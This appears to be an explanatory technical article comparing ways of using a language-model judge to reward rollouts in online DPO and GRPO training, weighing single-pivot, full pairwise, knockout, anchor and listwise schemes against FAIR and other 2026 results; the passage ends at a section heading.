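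GPT-OSS-120B does have biases as a judge. When Tan and colleagues had it check 200 original continuations for factual errors without a reference text, it labelled 21 per cent of them definite hallucinations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the team found to be the best evaluator on manual inspection, applied that label to 2 per cent under the same prompt.

The policy trained with the pivot and the one trained with the full comparison learned from the same judge, so the overlap doesn't obviously favour either. It could still widen the gap between them. If a policy learns the judge's preferences more completely from the full comparison, it also learns more of the odd ones, and these then raise its score in the evaluation.

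*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of policies trained to answer medical questions, gives some idea of the size of such effects. Its usual evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, had also served as a training judge. It gave 33.9 points to a policy trained on its own judgments and 33.8 to one trained on a DeepSeek model's. When an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, graded the same saved answers, the scores were 30.8 and 33.2, so the overlap had hidden a gap of 2.4 points. Most of the ranking stayed the same, however, and the pivot's losses in win rate are several times as large as that gap, though a medical score and a win rate aren't on the same scale.

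Two of the FAIR results suggest that the loss is real. The pivot policies did worse on the standard tests, which don't use a language model as the grader. In the safety runs, the training judge was a different model from the evaluator, yet the pivot still lost at least 11 points on ordinary passages. The size of the loss in the quality and factuality runs remains uncertain. Regrading the saved continuations with an unrelated model would give a better estimate without new training.

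### One kind of pivot, one run of each

The pivot runs made fewer comparisons than the full comparisons for quality and factuality, and they compared each rollout with a text from outside the group instead of with other rollouts. These results can't show whether the loss came from the smaller number of verdicts or the choice of opponent. A pivot drawn from the group of rollouts, which is what the paper's prose suggests, might have done better or worse. The team also didn't try other ways of using eight calls to judge eight rollouts, such as eight comparisons between randomly matched pairs. Their result is evidence against using the original continuation as a common rival, but only weak evidence against using fewer comparisons in general.

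These results all come from one small policy that continued text 128 tokens at a time. The quality of the rollouts relative to the human text would be different for a larger policy, or for one that answers users' questions, so the pivot might help more or less.

The tables also give one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. With 1,000 test passages, a win rate between 70 and 87 per cent has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so the choice of test passages does not explain a gap of 12 points between two policies. But the standard error does not measure how much the result would change if the team trained the same policy again with different random numbers. The swings on unsafe passages suggest that it may sometimes change a lot.

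### The same judge calls, spent differently

Anyone who can afford only eight judge calls per passage has another option, which is to generate fewer rollouts and compare them all. Tan and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but they trained policies with different numbers of rollouts, so their tables allow the comparison. For quality training it looks like this:

| Rollouts | Scheme | Judge calls per passage | Win rate | Coherence | Standard tests |
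|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full comparison | 1 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 49.4 |
| 4 | Full comparison | 6 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 49.9 |
| 8 | Pivot | 8 | 72.1 | 67.7 | 49.6 |
| 8 | Full comparison | 28 | 84.3 | 86.8 | 51.1 |
| 16 | Full comparison | 120 | 86.3 | 87.9 | 50.8 |

Four rollouts with a full comparison beat eight with the pivot on all three measures. They also needed two fewer calls and half as much text from the policy, so no saving justified the pivot in this setting. Eight rollouts with the pivot barely beat two rollouts with a single call, gaining 2.2 points in win rate and 0.1 in coherence with six more rollouts and seven more calls.

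The safety runs showed the same pattern in quality. Comparing all ten pairs among four rollouts and the original continuation produced a policy with a win rate of 63.0 on ordinary passages, compared with 59.6 for the pivot method, which used 16 comparisons. The pivot method scored higher on safety, with 89.0 against 85.2.

The same split is sharper in factuality training. With eight rollouts and the pivot, the win rate was 64.2, slightly below the 65.2 with two rollouts. But the factuality score was 55.7, far above the 48.8 with four rollouts and a full comparison. A larger group probably helps here because it gives the factuality judge more texts to choose from, at one call each. On factuality alone, the pivot run scored nearly as well as the full comparison of eight rollouts, with fewer than half the calls. It isn't clear that the pivot contributed to that score, though, because the team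 reports no run with factuality scores alone.

Going from 8 rollouts to 16 added 92 calls per passage and raised the win rate by 2.0 points, which is little more than the error from the choice of test passages. Scores on the standard tests fell slightly. Over a run of 2,000 steps, stopping at 8 rollouts would cut the calls from 61.4 million to 14.3 million. Replacing the full comparison with the pivot would then save another 10.2 million calls but lower the win rate by 12.2 points. For a team that wants to judge faster, using the smaller group is a much better first step than switching to the pivot.

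The uneven gains from adding rollouts make these losses of quality less certain. Doubling the rollouts from two to four raised the win rate by 5.6 points, the next doubling by 8.8 and the last by 2.0. For coherence, the gains were 3.6, 15.6 and 1.1. More rollouts should help by widening the gap between the best and the worst, but that gap grows by a little less with every doubling. If scores are roughly normal, it averages 1.1, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.5 standard deviations for 2, 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, which doesn't explain the large gain between four and eight. If the fully compared run with eight rollouts was lucky, the pivot's loss looks larger than it is. However, factuality training shows the same jump, from 69.0 with four rollouts to 83.1 with eight and 84.0 with 16, and the same luck twice is less likely. The finding that four fully compared rollouts beat the pivot doesn't depend on the run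 with eight, but it rests on a margin of 3.4 points between two single runs.

Tan and colleagues concede that their method is slower than next-token prediction, especially with rollouts, but argue that training methods should be designed for a future with more computing power. In their view, strong judges may prove better in the long run, particularly once new training text runs out and extra computation on ordinary pretraining stops helping. This is a reasonable defence of using a judge, but it is less helpful for deciding how many comparisons to make, because with full comparison each doubling of the rollouts roughly quadruples the calls to the judge. Computing demands already affect the team's choices. In later safety experiments they preferred the small fine-tuned judge, partly because GPT-OSS-120B needed separate machines and slowed training.

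## Why can a single pivot give a weaker training signal?

Tan and colleagues measured the loss from the pivot but did not isolate its cause, so any explanation has to be inferred from simple models of a judge and research from other settings. The likely causes are ties between rollouts, noise in single verdicts, and a pivot that is too strong or too weak for the rollouts compared with it.

### Ties

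Comparing each rollout once with a single pivot gives it a reward of 1 or 0, so eight rollouts share two reward levels. If every rollout is instead compared with every other, each wins between zero and seven comparisons, and all eight rewards differ if the judge is consistent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set two requirements for a reward in *RRC*, a paper on turning a judge's rankings into rewards. A better answer must get a higher reward than a worse one, and the difference in reward should reflect the difference in quality. A single comparison with a pivot meets neither requirement, because the best rollout and the fourth best may both beat the pivot and get the same reward.

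If each rollout independently has a 10 per cent chance of beating the pivot, all eight lose in 43 per cent of groups (0.9 to the eighth power), leaving no better and worse answer to pair. With a 50 per cent chance, complete ties almost disappear, but the group splits roughly in half, so DPO's "best" rollout comes from about four tied winners and its "worst" from about four tied losers. Comparing all eight rollouts with each other can never produce a complete tie, because the 28 wins do not divide equally among eight.

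Tan and colleagues do not say how they break ties when forming training pairs. Their only explicit rule for equal scores, that the earliest candidate wins, applies to an evaluation on mathematics and science questions. If the program takes the first highest and the first lowest score, it picks the same rollout as both chosen and rejected in a fully tied group, and the DPO loss has no gradient. If it draws two tied rollouts at random, their order is arbitrary, so training on the pair adds noise but, on average, no training signal.

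How much ties weaken the training signal is easy to calculate for a judge that makes no mistakes. The figures below assume that rollout quality follows a normal distribution and that DPO picks at random among tied rollouts. Quality is in standard deviations from the policy's average, and the last three columns cover only the groups that form a pair.

| Chance of beating the pivot | Groups with no pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
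|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | +0.80 | −0.80 | 1.60 |
| 30% | 5.8% | +1.16 | −0.50 | 1.66 |
| 10% | 43.0% | +1.75 | −0.19 | 1.95 |
| 1% | 92.3% | +2.67 | −0.03 | 2.69 |
| (Full comparison) | 0% | +1.42 | −1.42 | 2.85 |

At even odds the gap is 1.60, which lies between the 1.1 for two fully compared rollouts and the 2.1 for four. On all three measures, the policy that Tan and colleagues trained for quality with the pivot also scored between their two-rollout and four-rollout policies. Ties alone could therefore explain a loss of about this size. But the match may be a coincidence, because the paper does not report how often rollouts beat the pivot, and a real judge makes mistakes.

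With a strong pivot that only 10 per cent of rollouts beat, the chosen answer in this model is better on average than the best of eight in a full comparison, because groups without an unusually good rollout produce no training pair. However, those groups take up 43 per cent of the generation and judging.

The safety runs are some evidence that ties aren't the whole explanation. In those runs the judge answered each question five times, so if the team also repeated the questions in the pivot run, a rollout's quality score could take six values instead of two. The pivot still lowered the win rate by at least 11 points on ordinary passages. But the five answers to a question may nearly always agree, so most scores might still be 0 or 1.

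In factuality training, the pointwise factuality score could break ties in the quality verdicts, which should have left fewer groups without a pair. But a pair whose responses differ only in factuality gives the policy little signal about quality. This may be why the win rate fell further than in quality training.

GRPO would handle partial ties better than DPO, because it gives tied rollouts the same advantage and does not have to choose between them. If one rollout in eight beats the pivot, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A complete tie gives neither method a useful signal. Tan and colleagues tested the pivot only with DPO, so whether it would do less harm under GRPO is unknown.

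According to Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning with such judges usually uses the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict, with the policy's own most probable answer as the common rival. This probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so it could in principle avoid ties, but they note that it often collapses when the judge reasons first. The reasoning has usually determined the verdict by the time the judge writes it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and the near-ties return.

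### Noise in single verdicts

At even odds, a single verdict of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a full comparison of eight rollouts, each rollout gets seven verdicts, and their average has a standard deviation of only 0.19 if errors are independent. Reaching the same precision with a pivot would take seven calls per rollout, or 56 for the group, twice as many as the full comparison needs. The pivot needs more calls because half the information in each one is about the pivot, whose score isn't needed, whereas a call between two rollouts improves the estimates for both.

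Repeated calls are also worth less than calls with different opponents. Some of a judge's errors come from random sampling and vary from call to call. Others belong to a particular pairing, for instance when the judge misreads one text in the light of the other and does so every time. If $s^2$ is the variance of the first kind and $b^2$ that of the second, the error variance after $m$ calls is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{m} \ \text{ for } m \text{ repeats}, \qquad \frac{b^2 + s^2}{m} \ \text{ for } m \text{ different opponents}$$

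Neither removes a bias that affects every comparison involving a rollout, such as a judge's preference for long answers. With a biased judge, a full comparison measures the wrong quality more precisely.

Noise does the most harm when the pivot is strong. Suppose the human text is better than all eight rollouts and the judge errs in one call out of ten. At least one rollout then "beats" the pivot in 57 per cent of groups, the same share as in the earlier case where each rollout had a real 10 per cent chance of winning. Here every win is a mistake, but the training program can't distinguish the two cases.

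### An example with four rollouts

The Bradley-Terry model, which DPO already assumes, makes it possible to study ties and noise together. It gives each text a positive strength $w$, equal to $e$ raised to the power of its reward, and the chance that text $i$ beats text $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

In this example, four rollouts A, B, C and D have strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1. A beats B in two thirds of contests, C in 80 per cent and D in 89 per cent. A pivot of strength 3 lies in the middle of the group and loses to A in 73 per cent of contests and to D in 25 per cent. A pivot of strength 40 is much stronger than all four, and even A beats it only one time in six. The table gives the exact probability of each outcome, with ties broken at random. For comparison, the last row uses a single call between two rollouts drawn at random.

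| Scheme | Judge calls | No pair | Better one chosen | Worse one chosen | A chosen, D rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 6 | 0% | 91% | 9% | 34% |
| Pivot of strength 3 | 4 | 9% | 69% | 22% | 16% |
| Pivot of strength 40 | 4 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 5% |
| One random pair | 1 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 15% |

In this example, the well-matched pivot needs four calls to do roughly what a random comparison does in one. When it yields a pair, the order is right 76 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the random comparison. The strong pivot is a poor match and rarely yields a pair, but when it does, the order is also right 76 per cent of the time.

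The strengths in this example are invented, and the verdicts are noisy because the strengths are fairly close together. The middle pivot does better with wider gaps, and with an error-free judge it would always put A or B above C or D. Even the full comparison finds the pair A and D only a third of the time here, though it rarely gets the order of a pair wrong.

### A pivot that is too strong or too weak

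In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a verdict gives about the difference between two rewards is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a win. This is greatest when $p$ is 50 per cent. A verdict gives 36 per cent of that maximum when $p$ is 10 per cent, and 4 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent.

The human continuation was probably a strong pivot at first. When Tan and colleagues tested factuality prompts on 200 passages, GPT-OSS-120B judged 50.5 per cent of the original continuations free of hallucination, compared with 26.0 per cent of a model's. With the same prompt, GPT-4o produced a wider gap, 68.0 against 18.2 per cent. Factuality is only part of the quality verdict, but a policy that starts this far behind is likely to lose most of its early comparisons. It wins more often as it improves, so the same kind of pivot can be too strong at the start of training, about right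 in the middle and too weak at the end.

The odds also differ between passages, since web text ranges from careful articles to advertising and broken lists. Suppose rollouts have a 5 per cent chance of beating the human text on half of the passages and a 95 per cent chance on the other half. They win half of all contests, which would be ideal if it held for every passage, but all eight rollouts tie in 66 per cent of groups of eight.

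Differences in style may weaken the signal further. Tan and colleagues noticed that untuned judges tended to favour continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the context. A human continuation that ends neatly after 128 tokens could beat all eight rollouts for that reason alone. This kind of error pushes the verdicts on all the rollouts the same way, so it produces ties rather than changing their order. A pivot chosen from the same policy's rollouts is less likely to differ from all the others in style, though it may still be the best or worst of its group.

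### Verdicts that contradict each other

Comparing every text with a single pivot also assumes that verdicts are transitive, meaning that if A beats the pivot and the pivot beats C, then A would beat C. Judges' verdicts are not always transitive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers of 20 language models, and its verdicts contradicted each other more often when the models were closer in performance. When the study ranked the models by their results against one baseline, the ranking depended heavily on which model was the baseline.

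At the level of whole models, the contradictions mostly averaged out over many prompts. This averaging helps less in training, because DPO forms each pair from a single group of rollouts. Those rollouts all come from one policy answering one prompt, so they are often close in quality.

Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With B as the pivot, A wins and C loses, so the policy learns to prefer A to C, even though the judge would prefer C to A in a direct comparison. Comparing every pair gives each of the three one win and reveals the conflict. Wang and colleagues also query each pair several times, take the majority verdict, and then look for the ranking that overrides as few of the votes as possible.

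Cycles can arise by chance, so they do not prove that a judge has inconsistent standards. If three rollouts are equally good and the judge effectively picks the winner of each pair at random, they form a cycle a quarter of the time. Such cycles do little harm, since any order of equally good rollouts is as good as another.

A pivot can handle position bias, the judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular place in the prompt, better than a full comparison. If the pivot always comes second, every rollout gains or loses equally, so their ranking stays the same, though the odds become less even. In a full comparison with one call per pair, the effect depends on how the program orders the answers. If it always puts the earlier rollout first, rollout 1 is first in all its comparisons and rollout 8 in none. With eight equally good rollouts and a judge that picks the first answer 60 per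 cent of the time, rollout 1 has an expected reward of 0.6 and rollout 8 has 0.4. Random placement removes this advantage without extra calls.

Tan and colleagues trained their small judge on each example in both orders, which should reduce the bias. They count K(K−1)/2 calls for the comparisons during policy training, which is enough for only one order per pair.

### How many comparisons are necessary?

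These problems don't require the judge to compare every pair. In 1994, Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal published the basic results on finding the largest item, or sorting a list, when each comparison has a fixed chance of being wrong. For a fixed error rate, the number of comparisons is proportional to K for finding the best of K items and to K log K for sorting them. Comparing every pair, by contrast, takes a number proportional to K².

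A pivot wastes comparisons even when the judge makes no errors. Ten comparisons are enough to find both the best and the worst of eight rollouts, while the pivot method uses eight and identifies neither. The first four comparisons pair off the rollouts, three more find the best of the four winners, and another three find the worst of the four losers. For 16 rollouts, this pairing method takes 22 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

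With a noisy judge, some comparisons need repeating. The obvious method is to repeat each one until its result is nearly certain, but *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) explains that for sorting this increases the number of comparisons by a factor of log K, which the 1994 algorithm avoids. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes adaptive methods, which choose each comparison based on earlier results, from methods that fix all comparisons in advance. The pivot and the full comparison are both fixed in advance, while an adaptive method, such as a knockout tournament, has to wait for the results of one round before starting the next. The wait need not be long, because the number of rounds needed to find the best item with a number of comparisons proportional to K grows extremely slowly with K, according to *Instance-Optimality in the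 Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018).

A complete ranking is much more expensive. The 2023 sorting paper gives a lower bound of about

$$\frac{K \log_2 K}{1 - h(p)}, \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is now the chance of a wrong verdict. With 16 rollouts and an error rate of 10 per cent, the formula gives about 120, which happens to be the number of calls in a full comparison. The bound is meant for large K and near-certain success, so it is only a rough guide for 16 rollouts, and 120 single verdicts would not guarantee a perfect ranking either. It does suggest that the savings lie in finding a few good and bad rollouts and not in ranking all of them. This favours DPO over GRPO, which uses every reward in the group.

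The theory assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every comparison. But a language model may make the same error each time it repeats a comparison, in which case extra calls do not help. On the other hand, its errors are probably most common when it compares rollouts of similar quality, where they matter least.

### Does DPO need the very best and the very worst?

If DPO can learn well from less extreme pairs, judging becomes easier because the judge doesn't have to find the best and worst answers in the group. Xiao and colleagues' experiments suggested that the rejected answer doesn't need to be the worst one, since an answer about two standard deviations below the mean reward made a better training example than the lowest-scoring answer in a very large sample.

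In a theoretical analysis, *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm in the loss amplifies the effect of the rejected answer, which can dominate training. The probabilities of both answers may then fall, and the policy shifts towards texts unlike either. The choice of rejected answer therefore matters, but the analysis gives no reason to prefer the worst one.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives an ideal source of rejected answers. If the chosen answers come from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and training is to end at a target policy $\pi^*$, the rejected answers should follow

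$$\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, this is close to ordinary sampling. An answer the target policy makes ten times less probable gets only 1.26 times its usual weight, and one it makes ten times more probable gets 0.79 times. The ideal rejected answer is therefore slightly worse than average and far from the worst. But this result doesn't carry over directly to online DPO, where the chosen answer is the best of a group rather than an ordinary sample from the reference model.

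*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) instead favours a wide gap, arguing that pairs with large reward differences make training converge faster. According to the algebra in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), though, the size of an update depends on how far the policy's own preference between two answers differs from the preference implied by their rewards. A pair with a large gap therefore produces large updates at first, but only small ones once the policy has learned that gap.

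The case for finding a very good chosen answer is stronger. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that if the pairs contain no high-reward answers, the data may not determine which of those answers are best. It recommends that high-reward answers be well represented, rather than selecting pairs only for clear preferences.

If this is right, the judge should use most of its calls on the top of the group. Pairing one of the best two or three rollouts with any that is clearly worse may serve DPO about as well as pairing the best rollout with the worst. A pivot at even odds doesn't narrow the choice that far, because the chosen answer can still come from anywhere in the top half.

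## Which other comparison schemes need fewer judgments?

A comparison scheme determines which rollouts the judge reads together and how its verdicts become rewards. Several schemes fall between the single pivot and the full comparison, and the number of judgments they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts, K. Four papers from 2026 tested some of these schemes in training, but they used GRPO or a closely related method instead of online DPO, so not all of their findings carry over to online DPO.

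### How the schemes work

The smallest change to FAIR's method is to replace the outside text with one of the policy's own rollouts. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models to write, does this in a method called BRPO. The program picks a random rollout as the reference, and the judge compares each of the others with it, which takes K−1 calls for K rollouts. Each verdict becomes a positive or negative training signal.

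In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a later paper from FAIR, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) also draw the pivot at random from the group, but their judge compares each pair in both orders, which takes 2(K−1) calls. It gives both rollouts a score from 0 to 10 instead of only naming a winner. The pivot's reward is the average of its scores over all the comparisons, and every other rollout's reward is the average of its two scores. They prefer using a pivot to comparing the same number of randomly matched pairs because it puts all the scores on one scale.

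Another option is to compare each rollout with several fixed answers. Wang and colleagues call these answers anchors and generate them with a fixed copy of the model before training starts. The reward is proportional to the number of anchors the rollout beats. With $n$ anchors, this takes $nK$ calls.

In a ring, the program arranges the K rollouts in a circle and the judge compares each one with the next. This takes K calls in total and gives every rollout two verdicts.

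In a knockout, the judge compares the rollouts in pairs, the losers drop out, and the winners meet in the next round until one is left, which takes K−1 calls. If two strong rollouts meet in the first round, one of them finishes level with the weakest. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to plan trips and write research reports, uses seeding to try to prevent this. The judge first compares the rollouts with a pivot, the policy's own most probable answer, and the resulting scores set the seeds. The highest seed then meets the lowest, the second highest meets the second lowest, and so on. Seeding takes K−1 comparisons and the knockout another K−1. Rollouts are ranked by the round in which they lose, with ties broken by average score.

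Zhang and colleagues also tried two formats without seeding. Double elimination removes a rollout after its second loss and takes about 2K−2 comparisons. A Swiss tournament keeps every rollout in for about log₂K rounds, pairs those with the same win-loss record in each round, and breaks ties by the strength of past opponents.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a simple knockout several times, reshuffling the rollouts each time. A rollout gets one point for every match it wins, and its total across all knockouts determines its reward. The judge runs at temperature 0, so it should give the same answer whenever a comparison is repeated. Repeating the knockout helps because it produces new pairings.

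They also test a listwise version, in which the judge reads four rollouts at once and picks the best two to advance. The tournament stops when two rollouts remain. For eight rollouts, this takes three calls.

The table gives the number of calls for one prompt. Rounds are the steps that have to wait for earlier verdicts.

| Scheme | Calls | K = 8 | K = 16 | Rounds at K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise tournament, groups of four | K/2 − 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
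| Random rollout as pivot | K − 1 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| Knockout | K − 1 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Ring | K | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Swiss | (K/2) log₂K | 12 | 32 | 3 |
| Random pivot, both orders | 2(K − 1) | 14 | 30 | 1 |
| Seeded knockout | 2(K − 1) | 14 | 30 | 4 |
| Three knockouts | 3(K − 1) | 21 | 45 | 3 |
| Full comparison | K(K − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 1 |
| Eight anchors | 8K | 64 | 128 | 1 |

These figures assume one call per comparison, except for the random pivot in both orders. Zhang and colleagues judge every comparison in both orders, so their seeded knockout of eight rollouts takes 28 calls and their full comparison takes 56.

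The full comparison grows as K², although Wang and colleagues describe the growth of K(K−1)/2 as K log K.

### Several rivals instead of one

Wang and colleagues' results help explain what is wrong with a single pivot. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on open-ended requests, with eight rollouts per prompt. In one experiment, every method used the same number of judge queries. One method used all its queries on a single opponent, the policy's most probable answer, and took the majority verdict. The other two spread theirs across different opponents, either the other rollouts or the anchors. The judge was a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model.

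| Opponents | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, repeated verdicts | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| All other rollouts | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

The single-opponent scheme with repeated judgments came last on all four tests. Without the repeats, it scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval 2. Repeating the same comparison added 1.4 points, while comparing against other opponents added 4 to 5. This fits the theory that new opponents cancel more of the judge's errors than repeats do.

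Ties may explain part of the gap, because a majority verdict against one rival has only two possible values, so different responses can get the same reward. But when Wang and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over the repeated queries, which gives a finer reward, the AlpacaEval score fell to 30.1. These are single runs, and an AlpacaEval score has a standard error of nearly 2 points with 805 test prompts. The agreement across the four tests is better evidence than any single gap.

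The choice between anchors and a full comparison mattered much less. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, anchors scored 39.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and the full comparison scored 38.7. Anchors also scored higher on the other four tests, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. With the smaller judge, or with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, the higher-scoring method varied by test.

Training took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 with the full comparison, but anchors required more judgments. Comparing eight rollouts with eight anchors takes 64 judgments, more than twice the 28 in a full comparison. For K rollouts, anchors need fewer judgments only if there are fewer than (K−1)/2 of them, which means at most three for 8 rollouts or seven for 16. Wang and colleagues found that results improved as they added anchors and recommend about 8 to 16, so using them reduces the number of judgments only in larger groups. With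 64 rollouts, eight anchors would take 512 judgments and a full comparison 2,016.

The shorter training time must have another cause. It may be that ready-made anchors let the judge start before the whole group is complete, since Wang and colleagues' system overlaps judging with other work, but they don't break the times down. Their small judge, running as eight copies on eight GPUs, was not much of a bottleneck. Asking every anchor question eight times raised the number of calls per prompt from 64 to 512 but added only 1.2 hours to the training time. A large judge that reasons at length would probably add far more.

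Wang and colleagues argue for keeping the anchors fixed. Anchors drawn from the current policy would improve along with it, so an answer of constant quality would receive a lower reward over time. This matters less when training uses only reward differences within a group. Online DPO, for example, is unaffected if every rollout in a group loses a point. Fixed anchors can also become too weak as the policy improves, just as a human-written pivot can.

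Unlike comparison with anchors, the full comparison can reveal cycles in the judge's verdicts. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that resolves these cycles, the AlpacaEval score fell by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared solo scores, the random pivot, exhaustive pairing and listwise scoring on open-ended prompts. Qwen3-1.7B was both the policy and the judge, with eight rollouts for each of 1,000 user prompts. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, the win rate kept rising with the number of judgments. On creative writing and AlpacaEval 2.0, it mostly stopped improving once the judge compared rollouts in pairs. The benefit of extra comparisons therefore seems to depend on the task, at least with such a weak judge.

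### Knockouts with and without seeding

Zhang and colleagues compared tournament formats most directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on travel planning, with groups of eight rollouts. Each format ranked the rollouts, and the reward fell in equal steps from first place to last. The test had five tasks with 50 queries each, and the score is the percentage of cases in which two evaluating models preferred the policy's plan to a stronger model's.

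Their average scores favour the seeded knockout, with 32.5 per cent against 32.9 for the full comparison and 27.8 for the pivot alone. But nearly all of the difference comes from one task, finding places near a given location. The last column of this table is the average of the other four:

| Scheme | Comparisons | All five tasks | Finding places | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
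| Pivot | 7 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Full comparison | 28 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

The pivot did as well as the full comparison on the other four tasks, with a quarter of the comparisons. The seeded knockout came last on those tasks, though the differences are too small to mean much. On the place-finding task, the pivot scored 25 points lower than the full comparison. With 50 queries, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so the choice of queries is unlikely to explain the gap. Variation between training runs could explain it, and the paper gives only one result per format.

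This pivot was also better than FAIR's. It came from the policy itself, so it was probably close in quality to the other rollouts. The judge also scored both texts instead of only naming a winner, which should have made ties rarer. That may be why the pivot did little harm on four of the tasks.

The evidence for seeding is weaker than the averages suggest. Zhang and colleagues argue that random pairings eliminate good rollouts too early, but the table doesn't include a simple knockout without seeds. The closest comparison is double elimination, which used random pairings and the same number of comparisons. It scored 2.3 points lower on average than the seeded knockout, but that gap is smaller than the uncertainty from 250 test queries. Qwen3-Max, one of the two evaluating models, was also the judge in training.

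With the seeded knockout, the average score rose with group size, from 20.8 with 2 rollouts to 32.5 with 8 and 41.8 with 16. A seeded knockout of 16 rollouts takes 30 comparisons, only two more than a full comparison of 8, and the policy trained with it scored 8.9 points higher. In FAIR's experiments, by contrast, four fully compared rollouts beat eight compared with a pivot.

The two results are compatible because a knockout of 16 identifies one winner from a larger group, while a single pivot leaves ties at the top. With the larger group, the policy has to generate eight more plans and make the map and timetable calls that go with them. FAIR's short continuations would add much less generation.

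### Repeated knockouts and groups of four

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write research reports, with eight rollouts per query and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They measured quality on Deep Research Bench, using the same judge as evaluator. With three knockouts, each query took 21 calls instead of the 28 needed for a full comparison, training took 67.8 hours instead of 88.6, and the score after one pass through the training data (one epoch) was 52.28 instead of 46.25.

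This looks like a scheme that is both cheaper and better, but the ranking changed a good deal in the second epoch:

| Scheme | Calls per query | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
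| 1 tournament in fours | 3 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 tournaments in fours | 6 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 tournaments in fours | 9 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 tournaments in fours | 12 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 tournaments in fours | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Three knockouts went from first place to below the full comparison, while four knockouts gained almost nine points. Yang and colleagues suggest that such changes depend on the stage of training, with sharp eliminations helping early and softer selection helping later. That doesn't explain why three knockouts should be worse than both two and four in the second epoch. More knockouts measure the same ranking more precisely, so the score should rise or level off. The uneven scores look more like chance variation of several points between training runs, and each setting had only one run.

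Even so, the full comparison was never near the top. Yang and colleagues also regraded the policies from the first epoch with a different model, Qwen3-30B, which played no part in their training. The full comparison scored 35.50, and the tournaments (presumably in fours, the default stated in the appendix) scored between 38.64 and 43.06. The evaluator's preferences therefore don't account for the tournaments' lead. Three repeated gradings differed by only about a tenth of a point, but they don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

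The knockouts' lead nearly disappeared on HealthBench-Professional, a medical test. Policies trained with one, two, three and four knockouts scored 51.30, 52.54, 51.56 and 51.05, while the full comparison scored 51.69, ahead of three of them. Only the two-knockout setting both clearly beat the full comparison after each epoch and scored higher on this test. It needs half as many calls, but singling it out after seeing all the results biases the comparison in its favour.

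Making fewer calls also accounts for only part of the training time saved. Four knockouts take 28 calls, the same number as the full comparison, yet that run took 73.1 hours and the full comparison took 88.6. So of the 20.8 hours saved by three knockouts, only about 5 can come from making seven fewer calls. Yang and colleagues don't explain the other 15. The policies may have written reports of different lengths, or the program may have scheduled the calls differently.

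Their judge also generated almost no text, because the prompt asked for only the winner's number. If the judge reasoned for hundreds of tokens before each verdict, the number of calls would affect training time more.

One tournament in fours needs the fewest calls of any scheme in the table, but it did surprisingly well. With three calls per query, it beat the full comparison, which needs 28, by 2.5 points after the first epoch and 2.6 after the second. The judge also reads only 12 reports per query, compared with 14 in a single knockout and 56 in a full comparison.

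Listwise judging may suit FAIR's setting even better. A long passage takes up most of the prompt there, so two more continuations would lengthen the prompt by little more than a tenth. But the judge may make more mistakes when it has to keep four texts apart. Yang and colleagues don't report how accurate their judge was with two rollouts and with four, and the scores after training are too erratic to show whether accuracy fell.

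### The ring

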